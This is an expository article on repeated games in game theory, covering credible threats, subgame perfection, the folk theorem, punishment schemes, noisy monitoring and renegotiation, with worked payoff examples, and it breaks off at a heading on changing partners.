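# Subgame perfect equilibrium, reputation and trust-building in repeated games

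## The repeated game and what makes a threat credible

In a repeated game, the same people face the same choice again and again, and each can see what the others did before. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several people choose, uses repeated games to explain how people cooperate when no court or contract forces them to. For example, competing firms may keep their prices high without a written agreement, and farmers who share a pasture may limit their herds. In both cases, cheating would bring a gain today, but people hold back because it would bring a larger loss later. That explanation holds only if the others would actually impose the loss when the time came. Subgame perfect equilibrium makes this condition exact.

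The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1956 that many agreements hold only because a cheat would lose later opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), several game theorists of the 1950s conjectured that rational players could cooperate if a game went on long enough. The conjecture circulated as folklore, which is why its later, proved versions are called "folk theorems". Robert Aumann gave the first precise and general statement, with a proof, in 1959.

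### The two stage games

The stage game is the game that the players repeat in every round. The most common one is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each player's payoff depends on both choices. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
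|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

The extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, g, and the loss from cooperating with a defector, ℓ, are both positive. In a single meeting, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, because she gains g if the partner cooperates and avoids losing ℓ if the partner defects. So both players defect and get 0, though each would have gotten 1 if both had cooperated. Theorists usually add the condition that g is smaller than 1 + ℓ. Without it, two players who took turns exploiting each other could earn more than two who always cooperated.

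Any prisoner's dilemma can be rescaled to fit this table by subtracting the payoff for mutual defection from every entry, then dividing by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use the same scaling to compare experiments with quite different monetary payoffs. A standard textbook version has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which become 2, 1, 0 and −1 after rescaling. This version, in which g = ℓ = 1, will be the running example.

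In a trust game, only one player is tempted to cheat. An investor decides whether to hand a stake to a trustee. If she keeps it, both get 0. If she hands it over, the trustee can return it with a share of the profit, which leaves each of them with 1, or keep everything, which gives him 2 and her −1. The trustee moves last, and if they meet only once, he gains more by keeping everything. An investor who foresees this keeps the stake, and again both miss a payoff of 1. Buying from a distant seller or lending to a stranger looks more like this game than like the prisoner's dilemma, because one party has to go first.

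### Histories, strategies and the weight of the future

A history is the full list of what every player did in every round so far. A strategy is a plan that assigns a move to the first round and to each possible history after that, including histories that could not occur if the player followed the strategy. "Always defect" is a strategy, and so is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

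To compare strategies, players need a way to add up payoffs over time. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², one three rounds away has weight δ³, and so on. A payoff of 1 in every round forever is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

δ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each round. Suppose the players care about all rounds equally, but the game may end after any of them. The chance of reaching the round after next is δ², so the expected total is the same sum as before. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds if δ is 1/2 and four if it is 3/4. Experimenters rely on this reading because they can't run an infinite game in a laboratory, but they can roll a die after each round to decide whether to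 continue. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, find it natural for software agents too, since a machine may fail at any moment. Outside the laboratory, players usually value later rounds less and also face a chance that the game will end. A trader who values next month's income at 99% of this month's, and who expects a given customer to come back with probability 0.8, has a δ of about 0.79 (0.99 × 0.8) towards that customer.

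### Nash equilibrium and the empty threat

Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. This definition is weak in repeated games because it requires a player's plan to be optimal only along the course that play actually takes. If a threat works, nobody ever has to carry it out, so strategies can form a Nash equilibrium even if they rely on threats that nobody would carry out.

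Burkov and Chaib-draa give an example in which this matters. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2. A lone defector gets 3 and the player left cooperating gets −1. These payoffs fit a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection gives 0 to Player 1 and −2 to Player 2. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which means they cooperate until anyone defects and then defect forever. Player 1 can get 2 in every round by cooperating, or 3 once and 0 in every later round by defecting, so she cooperates if she is patient. Player 2 has no reason to defect either, so their strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

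If Player 1 defects anyway, the plan requires Player 2 to defect forever and lose 2 a round, when he could keep cooperating and lose only 1. A rational Player 2 would not carry out this punishment, so the threat that was meant to sustain cooperation is not credible. Player 1 can foresee this, so she expects defection to earn her 3 in every round instead of only once.

Subgame perfect equilibrium rules such cases out. A subgame is what remains of the game after some history. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, this means that no player may gain by failing to punish a deviator, or by failing to punish someone who failed to punish a deviator, and so on.

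The German economist Reinhard Selten arrived at subgame perfection through experiments he was running in the early 1960s on markets with a few competing firms. The full model was too hard to solve. A simplified version had a solution that seemed natural to him, but it also had many other equilibria. In *Biographical*, his memoir for the Nobel Foundation, Selten recalls that he defined the concept to describe what set his solution apart. He published it in a 1965 paper and did not suspect that people would later quote the paper almost exclusively for that definition.

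### Checking one move at a time

A repeated game without a fixed end has infinitely many histories, and after each one a player could depart from her strategy in infinitely many ways. The one-shot deviation principle makes subgame perfection practical to check. In a game with discounting, strategies are subgame perfect if and only if no player, after any history, can gain by changing a single move and then returning to her strategy.

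*Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, gives a short proof in two steps. Suppose first that some plan does better than a player's strategy and differs from it in only finitely many moves. If changing the last of these moves back removes the gain, that move was profitable by itself. If the gain survives, the same test can be repeated on the plan without that change, and eventually it finds a single profitable change. Suppose instead that the better plan differs in infinitely many moves. Because of discounting, distant rounds are worth so little that the player can drop every change after some date and still keep at least half of her gain. That leaves only finitely many changes, so the first step applies.

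The one-shot deviation principle can fail without discounting. Suppose one person chooses a or b in each of infinitely many rounds, and receives 1 if she chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If she always chooses b, she gets 0, and changing any single b to a doesn't help, even though always choosing a would give her 1.

In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces the result to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the mathematics of one person's decisions over time. That work applies to games because each player faces a one-person problem once the other players' strategies are fixed.

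### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round ten, there are no later rounds for their choices to affect, so both defect, whatever has happened before. Both know this in round nine, so they know that nothing they do will change what happens in round ten, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is to defect in every round, and the argument would be the same for a thousand rounds.

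The same holds for the trust game and for any stage game with a single Nash equilibrium. *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (2025) shows this for a small centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass the move on. When the game is played five times, the players stop at every opportunity in the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Other equilibria appear once play extends beyond the finite horizon.

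Players can still cooperate in a game with a known end if they have a credible way to punish each other in the last round. The LSE notes add a third action to a game of this kind, so that the stage game has two equilibria, a good one that gives each player 4 and a bad one that gives each 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, and the most a player can get by cheating on a cooperator is 6. The players meet twice and plan to cooperate in the first round, then play the good equilibrium if both did so and the bad one if not. Keeping to the plan yields 5 + 4δ and cheating yields 6 + δ, so they cooperate in the first round if δ is at least 1/3. The threat is credible because, if each player expects the other to play the bad equilibrium in the last round, neither can do better by playing something else. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so its players can't make this threat.

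When the end is random, backward induction cannot start because the players never know that a round is the last. After every round they face the same prospect as before. At δ = 1/2 the game lasts two rounds on average. Announcing in advance that there will be exactly two rounds rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but a random end with the same average length can allow it, depending on g.

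### How patient the players must be

The one-shot deviation principle shows when two players' grim trigger strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Histories fall into two groups.

In the first, somebody has already defected, and both players now defect forever. A player who cooperated once would lose ℓ in that round and change nothing afterwards, so she defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in Burkov and Chaib-draa's game, the punishment repeats the stage game's equilibrium, so nobody has to make a sacrifice to carry it out.

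In the other group, everyone has cooperated so far. Going on cooperating is worth 1/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 1 + g now and 0 in every later round. So a player cooperates if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = ℓ = 1, the threshold is 1/2. At δ = 3/4, cooperation is worth 4 and defection is worth 2. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth about 1.67 and defection is still worth 2, so the players defect. A stronger temptation to defect raises the threshold, which is 3/4 when g = 3.

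No strategies can sustain permanent mutual cooperation in equilibrium if δ is less than g/(1 + g). A player can always secure at least 0 by defecting in every round, so no punishment can be harsher than grim trigger, which already holds her to 0 for ever.

Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that the condition does not depend on ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. That loss makes no difference to a player who is certain that her partner is using grim trigger. Real players are seldom certain, so this is an obvious place where the theory could go wrong. The condition also shows only when cooperation is possible. "Always defect" repeats the equilibrium of the stage game, so it is a subgame perfect equilibrium at every value of δ, and above the threshold both it and grim trigger are equilibria.

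The threshold is also 1/2 in the trust game, and the derivation is shorter. Suppose the investor hands over her stake every round until the trustee keeps it, and never again after that. Returning the stake every round is worth 1/(1 − δ) to the trustee and keeping it is worth 2, so he returns it if δ is at least 1/2. Only his patience matters, because the investor cannot gain by cheating. Her threat is also credible, because once she expects him to keep whatever he receives, she would lose 1 by handing over a stake.

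### Why tit-for-tat usually fails the test

Two players who both use tit-for-tat are hardly ever in subgame perfect equilibrium, although it seems a more sensible way to keep a partner honest than the unforgiving grim trigger. Tit-for-tat became famous through its success in computer tournaments. When both players use it, they cooperate in every round, and in the running example they are in Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2.

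A tit-for-tat player's next move depends only on the previous round, so there are four kinds of history to check. In the table, "she" is the player whose incentives we are checking, C stands for cooperate and D for defect. Her partner uses tit-for-tat throughout, and she returns to it after deviating once.

| Last round (she, he) | Her move under tit-for-tat | Her payoffs if she follows it | Her payoffs if she departs once | She follows it only if |
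|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | 1, 1, 1, … | 1+g, −ℓ, 1+g, −ℓ, … | δ(1+ℓ) ≥ g |
| C, D | D | 1+g, −ℓ, 1+g, −ℓ, … | 1, 1, 1, … | g ≥ δ(1+ℓ) |
| D, C | C | −ℓ, 1+g, −ℓ, 1+g, … | 0, 0, 0, … | δ(1+g) ≥ ℓ |
| D, D | D | 0, 0, 0, … | −ℓ, 1+g, −ℓ, 1+g, … | ℓ ≥ δ(1+g) |

The first row shows where the conditions come from. If she defects once after mutual cooperation, he copies her defection in the next round while she copies his earlier cooperation, and they keep swapping roles every round after that. This alternating stream is worth (1 + g − δℓ)/(1 − δ²) to her, while steady cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much when, after multiplying both values by 1 − δ², 1 + δ ≥ 1 + g − δℓ, which is the condition in the table.

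The second row compares the same two streams with the roles reversed. The echo must be no better for her than steady cooperation, or she would defect first, and no worse, or she would not punish a partner who has just defected. Both conditions hold only if g = δ(1 + ℓ). The last two rows together likewise require ℓ = δ(1 + g). Subtracting one equation from the other gives g − ℓ = −δ(g − ℓ), so g must equal ℓ, and δ must equal exactly g/(1 + g).

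In the running example, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only when δ = 1/2. Above that value, greater patience weakens the incentive to retaliate. At δ = 3/4, a player whose partner has just defected gets a discounted total of about 2.86 by retaliating, as tit-for-tat requires, and 4 by letting the defection pass. She therefore lets it pass, and a partner who foresees this has no reason to fear retaliation. The problem doesn't show while both players cooperate. After a single mistake, though, two players who stuck to tit-for-tat would take turns defecting forever and average 1/2 a round instead of 1.

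Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived these conditions and called the equilibrium "accidental" because it depends on a coincidence between the payoffs and the discount factor. They also proved a more general result about reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's past moves and ignore the player's own. If either player uses a reactive strategy, the only subgame perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in the other player's discount factor is the one in which both always defect.

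A player using a reactive strategy looks only at her partner's moves, so she cannot tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment for her own. Even grim trigger is not subgame perfect if each player defects forever only after the *other* has defected. A player who has just cheated a cooperating partner would then have to cooperate in the next round, because her partner has not yet defected. She would lose ℓ, since her partner will now defect whatever she does, so she would rather defect again. In the subgame perfect version, a defection by either player ends cooperation for both, so they always agree on whether the punishment has begun.

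## Theory of fixed partners: the folk theorem and its punishments

Grim trigger can sustain permanent mutual cooperation, but patient players can also sustain many other arrangements, including very unequal ones. The folk theorem describes the full range. It is stated in terms of average payoffs, meaning the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so that a payoff of 1 in every round averages 1. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some pattern of play produces it on average.

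Ann and Bob play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1. Both cooperate for three rounds, then Ann defects for two rounds while Bob keeps cooperating, and the pattern repeats. Ann averages about 1.4 a round and Bob about 0.2. If any departure from the pattern leads both to defect forever, this is a subgame perfect equilibrium at δ = 0.95. Bob is most tempted to defect in the last of the three cooperative rounds, just before his two bad ones. Defecting then would bring him 2 and nothing afterwards, while keeping to the pattern is worth about 3.6 in total discounted payoff, so he puts up with the exploitation.

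### Threatening to return to a stage-game equilibrium

James Friedman proved the simplest version of the theorem in 1971. If feasible payoffs give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, and the players are patient enough, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with those payoffs.

To see why, suppose player i gets v in every round under the arrangement and e in the stage-game equilibrium, and that she can gain at most d in a single round by deviating. The players keep to the arrangement until somebody deviates, and then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. A deviation gains her d once and costs her v − e in every later round. A payoff of 1 in every round from the next one on is worth δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ) today, so she keeps to the arrangement if

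d ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (v − e).

The factor δ/(1 − δ) is 1 when δ is 1/2, 9 when δ is 0.9 and 99 when δ is 0.99. It grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so for patient enough players the loss outweighs any gain. As with grim trigger, the punishment is credible because it only repeats a stage-game equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, d is g and v − e is 1, so the threshold for δ is the familiar g/(1 + g). If payoffs vary from round to round, as Bob's do, the same condition must hold at every point in the pattern.

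Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that the number of players does not appear in this inequality. As long as everyone sees what everyone else does, a large group needs no more patience than a pair.

### Harsher punishments and how to make them credible

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she plays her best reply. No equilibrium can give her less, since she can always play a best reply to what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 0, and grim trigger already holds a player who cheats to that payoff. In many other games, players can hurt each other more than they would by returning to the stage-game equilibrium.

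To illustrate, we can add a third action, P (for "punish"), to the running example. A player who chooses P loses 2 whatever the other player does, and an opponent who chooses another action gets −1. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **P** | −2 | −2 | −2 |

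Nobody would play P in a single meeting, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the stage game. But the minmax payoff is now −1, the best anyone can get against P. Bob could threaten to play P forever if Ann cheats, but he would prefer not to carry out the threat, because he would lose 2 a round to hold her to −1.

One remedy is to threaten Bob with a punishment of his own if he fails to punish Ann. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show how this can fail. In their example, punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, so he will do it only under threat of a longer punishment. Whoever carries out that longer punishment must be threatened with an even longer one, and so on. Without discounting, the punishments can keep growing, and Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein proved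 a folk theorem for that case in the 1970s. With discounting, distant rounds count for so little that even an endless punishment has limited force, and eventually no punishment is severe enough to enforce the one before it.

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solved this by having both players punish simultaneously. After either player deviates, each minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the original arrangement. If either refuses to take part, the punishment starts again. Refusing only postpones the return to better payoffs, so the players need no further threats. This construction lets patient players sustain every feasible pair of payoffs above the minmax level.

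In the game with P, a single round of mutual P is enough. Suppose Ann and Bob cooperate, respond to any defection with one round in which both play P, and then cooperate again. There are two temptations to check:

- Cheating on a cooperating partner gains Ann 1 today. In the next round she gets −2 instead of 1, which costs her 3δ. She cooperates if δ is at least 1/3.
- Refusing to play P also gains her 1 today, because she gets −1 instead of −2. The punishment then starts again, so in the next round she gets −2 instead of 1, which again costs her 3δ. She takes part if δ is at least 1/3.

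Grim trigger needs a δ of at least 1/2 in this game. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth about 1.67, while cheating is worth 2 under grim trigger but only about 1.47 if a round of mutual P follows. The short punishment works better because it is worse while it lasts, and the prospect of cooperating again gives both players a reason to carry it out. No other punishment could bring the threshold below 1/3, because at that value a player who has cheated already averages exactly −1, her minmax payoff, from the start of the punishment.

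Dilip Abreu calls this plan a simple penal code in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988). He described a strategy profile as a set of paths, each a sequence of moves for all players. The players start on one path, and when a player deviates, everyone switches to the punishment path for that player. This path is the same whether she broke the original arrangement, cheated during someone else's punishment or resisted her own. In the game with P, both players have the same punishment path.

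An optimal penal code punishes each player who deviates with the equilibrium that is worst for her. If any set of credible threats can sustain an arrangement, these punishments can too, because they deter deviation at least as well and are themselves equilibria. Testing whether players can sustain an arrangement without randomizing therefore requires considering only one punishment per player, rather than every possible response to every possible history.

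Requiring threats to be credible sometimes leaves the possible equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, give conditions under which subgame perfect equilibria can produce exactly the same payoffs as Nash equilibria for every δ above some threshold below 1. The game with P meets these conditions.

### Rewarding the players who punish

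With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that minmaxes everyone at once. Fudenberg and Maskin's construction for this case has three phases, which Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, sets out step by step:

1. The players follow the arrangement they want to sustain.
2. If one of them deviates, the others minmax her for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Afterwards, everyone moves permanently to a new arrangement. It gives the deviator less than she had at first, and it gives each of the others a small bonus compared with what that player would have received after deviating herself.

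Anyone who deviates during the second or third phase becomes the new target, and the second phase starts again.

The second phase lasts long enough to wipe out the gain from a deviation. The target cannot gain by resisting, because she is already playing her best reply and resisting would only prolong her punishment. A player who refuses to punish her avoids a loss for a limited number of rounds but gives up his bonus forever. A bonus of 0.1 a round is worth a total of about 10 at δ = 0.99 and about 100 at δ = 0.999, so a patient player accepts the loss.

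Minmaxing sometimes requires the punishers to randomize. In matching pennies, for example, a player can win every time if the opponent's choice is predictable. But a punisher might secretly favor whichever action gives him a higher payoff, since the others see only what he plays, not the probabilities he used. Fudenberg and Maskin adjust his later bonus to offset the difference in payoff, so that he is indifferent between the actions.

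The bonus must reward the punishers without also rewarding the player they punished, which can be impossible. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, three players each choose one of two options. All three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so each player's minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives them an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

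In the proof, each player picks the first option with some probability. At least two of these three probabilities must be on the same side of 1/2 (or equal to it), so there is an option that two players each choose with probability at least 1/2. If the third player chooses it too, all three match with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So in any round, some player can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/4. Let w be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. A player who deviates in this way gets at least 1/4 now and at least w on average afterwards, so an equilibrium that pays w must satisfy w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/4.

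Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such games with a full-dimension condition, which requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. With three players the set must be three-dimensional, but here it lies on a line because all three always get the same payoff. When the condition holds, the players can adjust one person's payoff without changing the others', which makes the bonuses possible. The theorem then holds for any number of players, so if they are patient enough, every feasible combination of payoffs above the minmax level is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium. Two players don't need the condition because they can minmax each other at the same time.

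Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, show that the theorem does not require full dimension. It is enough that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that become identical after a change of scale and starting point. An equilibrium has to deter only one player at a time, so the players only need to treat a deviator differently from one other player who might refuse to punish her. They also suggest a repair for a small error that Peter Sorensen had pointed out to them in the 1986 construction.

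### Linked games and changing stakes

The models so far repeat a single stage game, but real partners often deal with each other in several matters at once. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) studied when competing in several markets helps firms keep prices high.

Suppose Ann and Bob play two prisoner's dilemmas in every round, one with g = 0.5 and one with g = 2, and that δ is 0.6. Future cooperation in either game is then worth 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If they treat the games separately, they can cooperate in the first, where cheating gains 0.5, but not in the second, where it gains 2. If a defection in either game instead ends cooperation in both, someone who cheats may as well cheat in both. That gains 2.5 but forfeits future cooperation worth 3, so Ann and Bob can cooperate in both games. Linking the games lets the surplus deterrence from the first make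 up the shortfall in the second.

Linking two identical games doesn't help. If g is 2 in both, the gain from cheating is 4 and the loss is still 3. Summarizing Bernheim and Whinston's results, Neubauer (1999) explains that firms benefit from contact across markets when the markets or the firms differ. For example, if each firm has lower costs in a different market, each can stay out of the other's market.

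Stakes can also change over time. The players then compare today's temptation with the value of cooperating in all later rounds, so it matters whether the stakes are rising or falling. If every payoff grows by 10% a round, a δ of 0.6 works like one of 0.66, and future cooperation is worth about 1.9 times today's cooperative payoff instead of 1.5. If payoffs shrink by 10% a round, it is worth only about 1.2 times as much. (Partners can also raise the stakes on purpose, to build trust.)

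Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) applies this comparison to firms whose demand fluctuates at random. In each period the firms observe demand and then set their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others wins the whole market, so with N firms it earns N times its usual share of the profit. This gain is larger when demand is high. The punishment is that prices fall to cost forever, which is equally severe in a boom and a slump because expected future demand is the same in both. Firms are therefore most tempted to cheat in a boom.

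When demand is too high for the monopoly price to hold, the firms in this model agree on a lower price, just low enough to remove the temptation to cheat. As demand rises further, this price falls. No firm cheats, and the firms never carry out the punishment. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's model, by contrast, firms cannot observe demand directly and price wars break out.

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Let g = 1 and δ = 3/4, and suppose that each round has a one-in-five chance of carrying ten times the normal payoffs. The average stake is 2.8, so future cooperation is worth 3 × 2.8 = 8.4, which is too little to deter a player who can gain 10 by defecting in a big round. The players can still agree to cooperate only in normal rounds. Future cooperation is then worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, more than the 1 a player gains by defecting in a normal round.

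### Long games with a known end

Players who know which round is last can still use a good stage-game equilibrium as a reward and a bad one as a punishment, if the stage game has both. Benoit and Krishna (1985) used this idea to prove a folk theorem in *Finitely Repeated Games*. If each player has at least two equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, then a long enough repeated game has subgame perfect equilibria whose average payoffs are arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level. With three or more players, the theorem also requires the full-dimension condition or something like it.

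The players set aside some rounds at the end for rewards and punishments. If the good equilibrium pays a player 3 more per round than the bad one, and she discounts little, ten such rounds are enough to threaten her with a loss of about 30. The number of rounds they need does not depend on how long the whole game lasts, so in a very long game the final phase hardly affects the average payoff.

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that it can be enough for just one player to have two equilibrium payoffs at the outset. The others can use the final rounds to control her behavior, which may then serve to reward or punish a second player, and so on until everyone faces a threat.

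The players could also create the threat themselves. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1996) consider two partners in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, where a lone defector gains 3. At the start, each pays a small sum into a fund that grows to 6 by the end. Each then proposes a division of the fund, and they receive the money only if their proposals match. Any division is an equilibrium, so they can plan to split the fund equally if both have cooperated and to give a cheat nothing. A player who cheats in the last round would therefore lose a share worth 3, which cancels the gain. If the game is long enough and the players are patient enough, the fund lets them sustain the full range of payoffs in the folk theorem.

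An endless game, on the other hand, does not guarantee that cooperation is possible. Benoît and Krishna describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor falls over time towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. With g = 1, the threshold for cooperation is 1/2, so the discount factor stays above it and the folk theorem holds. With g = 1.5, the threshold is 0.6. The discount factor eventually falls below that, after which cooperation is impossible, and backward induction rules it out in the earlier rounds as well.

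### When the players see only a noisy signal

All of these results assume that players see exactly what the others did. Business partners may see only their joint results, which also depend on luck. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the theorem to games in which everyone observes the same noisy signal. Their result requires that, for any two players, a deviation by one changes the probabilities of the signals differently from any deviation by the other. In Wolitzky's statement of the result, if this holds for every efficient combination of actions, patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a stage-game equilibrium. A further condition on the signals extends this to all payoffs above the minmax level.

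For example, suppose a designer and a manufacturer make a product together, and each can secretly shirk. The product succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work and 0.5 if one shirks. Shirking saves effort worth 0.3.

If the partners learn only whether the product succeeded, they can't tell from a failure who shirked. Both are deterred from shirking only if each expects to lose at least 1 in future profits after a failure. But even when both work, one product in five fails, and both take this loss.

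Now suppose a failed product shows either a design fault or a manufacturing fault. Each has a probability of 0.1 if both partners work, and shirking by the designer raises the probability of a design fault to 0.4. The partners can transfer 1 unit of future profit from the designer to the manufacturer after a design fault, or the reverse after a manufacturing fault. Shirking then lowers the designer's expected future profit by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which equals what she saves by shirking. The transfer leaves total profit unchanged, so the partners no longer have to destroy value to deter each other from shirking.

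Two partners with two actions each need at least three possible signals for this. According to *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), a summary of the paper, the 1994 results show that a well-known earlier partnership example was inefficient because it had too few possible outcomes.

The theorem can hold even when the signals are not very informative, because patient enough players can attach large rewards and punishments to weak evidence. The weaker the evidence, the more patience they need. Wolitzky describes results for large groups that observe only one overall measure, such as the pollution in a shared lake. As the group grows, each person has less influence on the measure, so if the players' patience stays the same, they end up behaving almost as they would in a single round. The problem is much smaller if the group can monitor its members separately.

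### The objection that the theorem allows almost anything

Benoît and Krishna write that folk theorems typically leave the set of equilibrium outcomes "essentially unrestricted". Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, argues that subgame perfection also rules out almost no observable behavior over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Someone who watched a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma could explain nearly any sequence of moves as part of some equilibrium.

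One reply is that the theorem concerns very patient players, and the theory makes much more definite predictions when δ is given. Fudenberg and Maskin note that in the prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1, constant defection is the only equilibrium if δ is below 1/2. The inequalities also have testable implications. Cooperation should become harder to sustain when the temptation grows, when the relationship is less likely to continue or when the signals get worse.

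This reply does not help above the threshold, where cooperation and defection are both equilibria. Economists often add the assumption that the players will choose the equilibrium that is best for them, as Rotemberg and Saloner do for their firms. Wolitzky mentions what Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call the "missing choreographer" problem: the theory does not explain how players come to agree on one equilibrium out of many. Experiments are needed to find out which one people choose.

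Fudenberg and Maskin suggested another way to narrow the range of outcomes. In a game with a known end, a small chance that a player is irrational can make cooperation possible. Different kinds of irrationality support different outcomes, so one might reject the outcomes that depend on an implausible kind. Benoît and Krishna later showed that a single kind of irrationality can support every outcome in the range, so its plausibility gives no basis for choosing between them.

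The objection therefore holds when the folk theorem is used as a forecast. The theorem is more useful for checking whether a particular arrangement could last and what threats that would require.

### The objection that partners would renegotiate

Subgame perfection ensures that no player gains by abandoning a punishment alone. But if the punishment hurts both players, they might agree to abandon it. If Ann defects once under grim trigger, she and Bob each face a payoff of 0 forever. Either could propose going back to cooperating, which would be better for both. If Ann expects Bob to agree, the punishment no longer deters her from defecting in the first place.

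Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection precise. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no history leads to a continuation that is worse for both players than the continuation after some other history. Grim trigger fails this test. A round of mutual P also fails it, because both players would rather skip the round and cooperate at once.

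Cooperation can nevertheless survive if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after Ann cheats, she has to cooperate for one round while Bob defects, and then both cooperate again. If she refuses, she faces the same punishment in the next round. With g = ℓ = 1, the conditions are as follows:

- Cheating gains Ann 1 today and gives her −1 instead of 1 in the next round, so she cooperates if 2δ ≥ 1.
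- Refusing the punishment also gains her 1 today, because she gets 0 instead of −1. It too gives her −1 instead of 1 in the next round, so she accepts the punishment if 2δ ≥ 1.

Like grim trigger, this works whenever δ is at least 1/2. But Bob now gets 2 during the punishment and would lose 1 by agreeing to skip it, so Ann can't persuade him to. Both understand that his defection is a punishment for hers, so it doesn't set off the endless retaliation that a mistake causes between two tit-for-tat players.

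Farrell and Maskin proved a general version for two patient players. An arrangement can be weakly renegotiation-proof if, for each player, there is a pair of actions in which her best reply to the other player's action gives her less than the arrangement does, while the pair itself gives the other player at least as much as the arrangement does. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) corrects a mistake in one step of their proof, and the result still holds.

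The requirement rules out some cooperation. In the game with P, mutual P sustained cooperation for δ as low as 1/3. A renegotiation-proof punishment must begin with a round in which the victim gets at least 1, so the victim can't play P. If the players don't randomize, the cheat can then secure at least 0 by defecting, and the threshold goes back up to 1/2.

Renegotiation does less harm to cooperation when players are very patient. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof when δ is close enough to 1. Efficient means that no other feasible outcome would be better for both players. Being able to renegotiate therefore changes how two patient partners can punish each other, but they can usually still cooperate efficiently.

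How far to take the objection is a matter of judgment. Farrell and Maskin point out that if players always treated the past as irrelevant, no threat would work and repetition could never sustain cooperation. Under their weak test, past play can affect which player does better, but it cannot make both worse off. Their stronger test also compares an equilibrium with alternatives outside the players' original plan, but some games have no equilibrium that passes it.

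Miller and Watson instead model the negotiation itself, including what happens if the players fail to agree. In their theory, how well the players can do together depends heavily on their relative bargaining power.

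## Theory of changing partners: contagion, gossip and records

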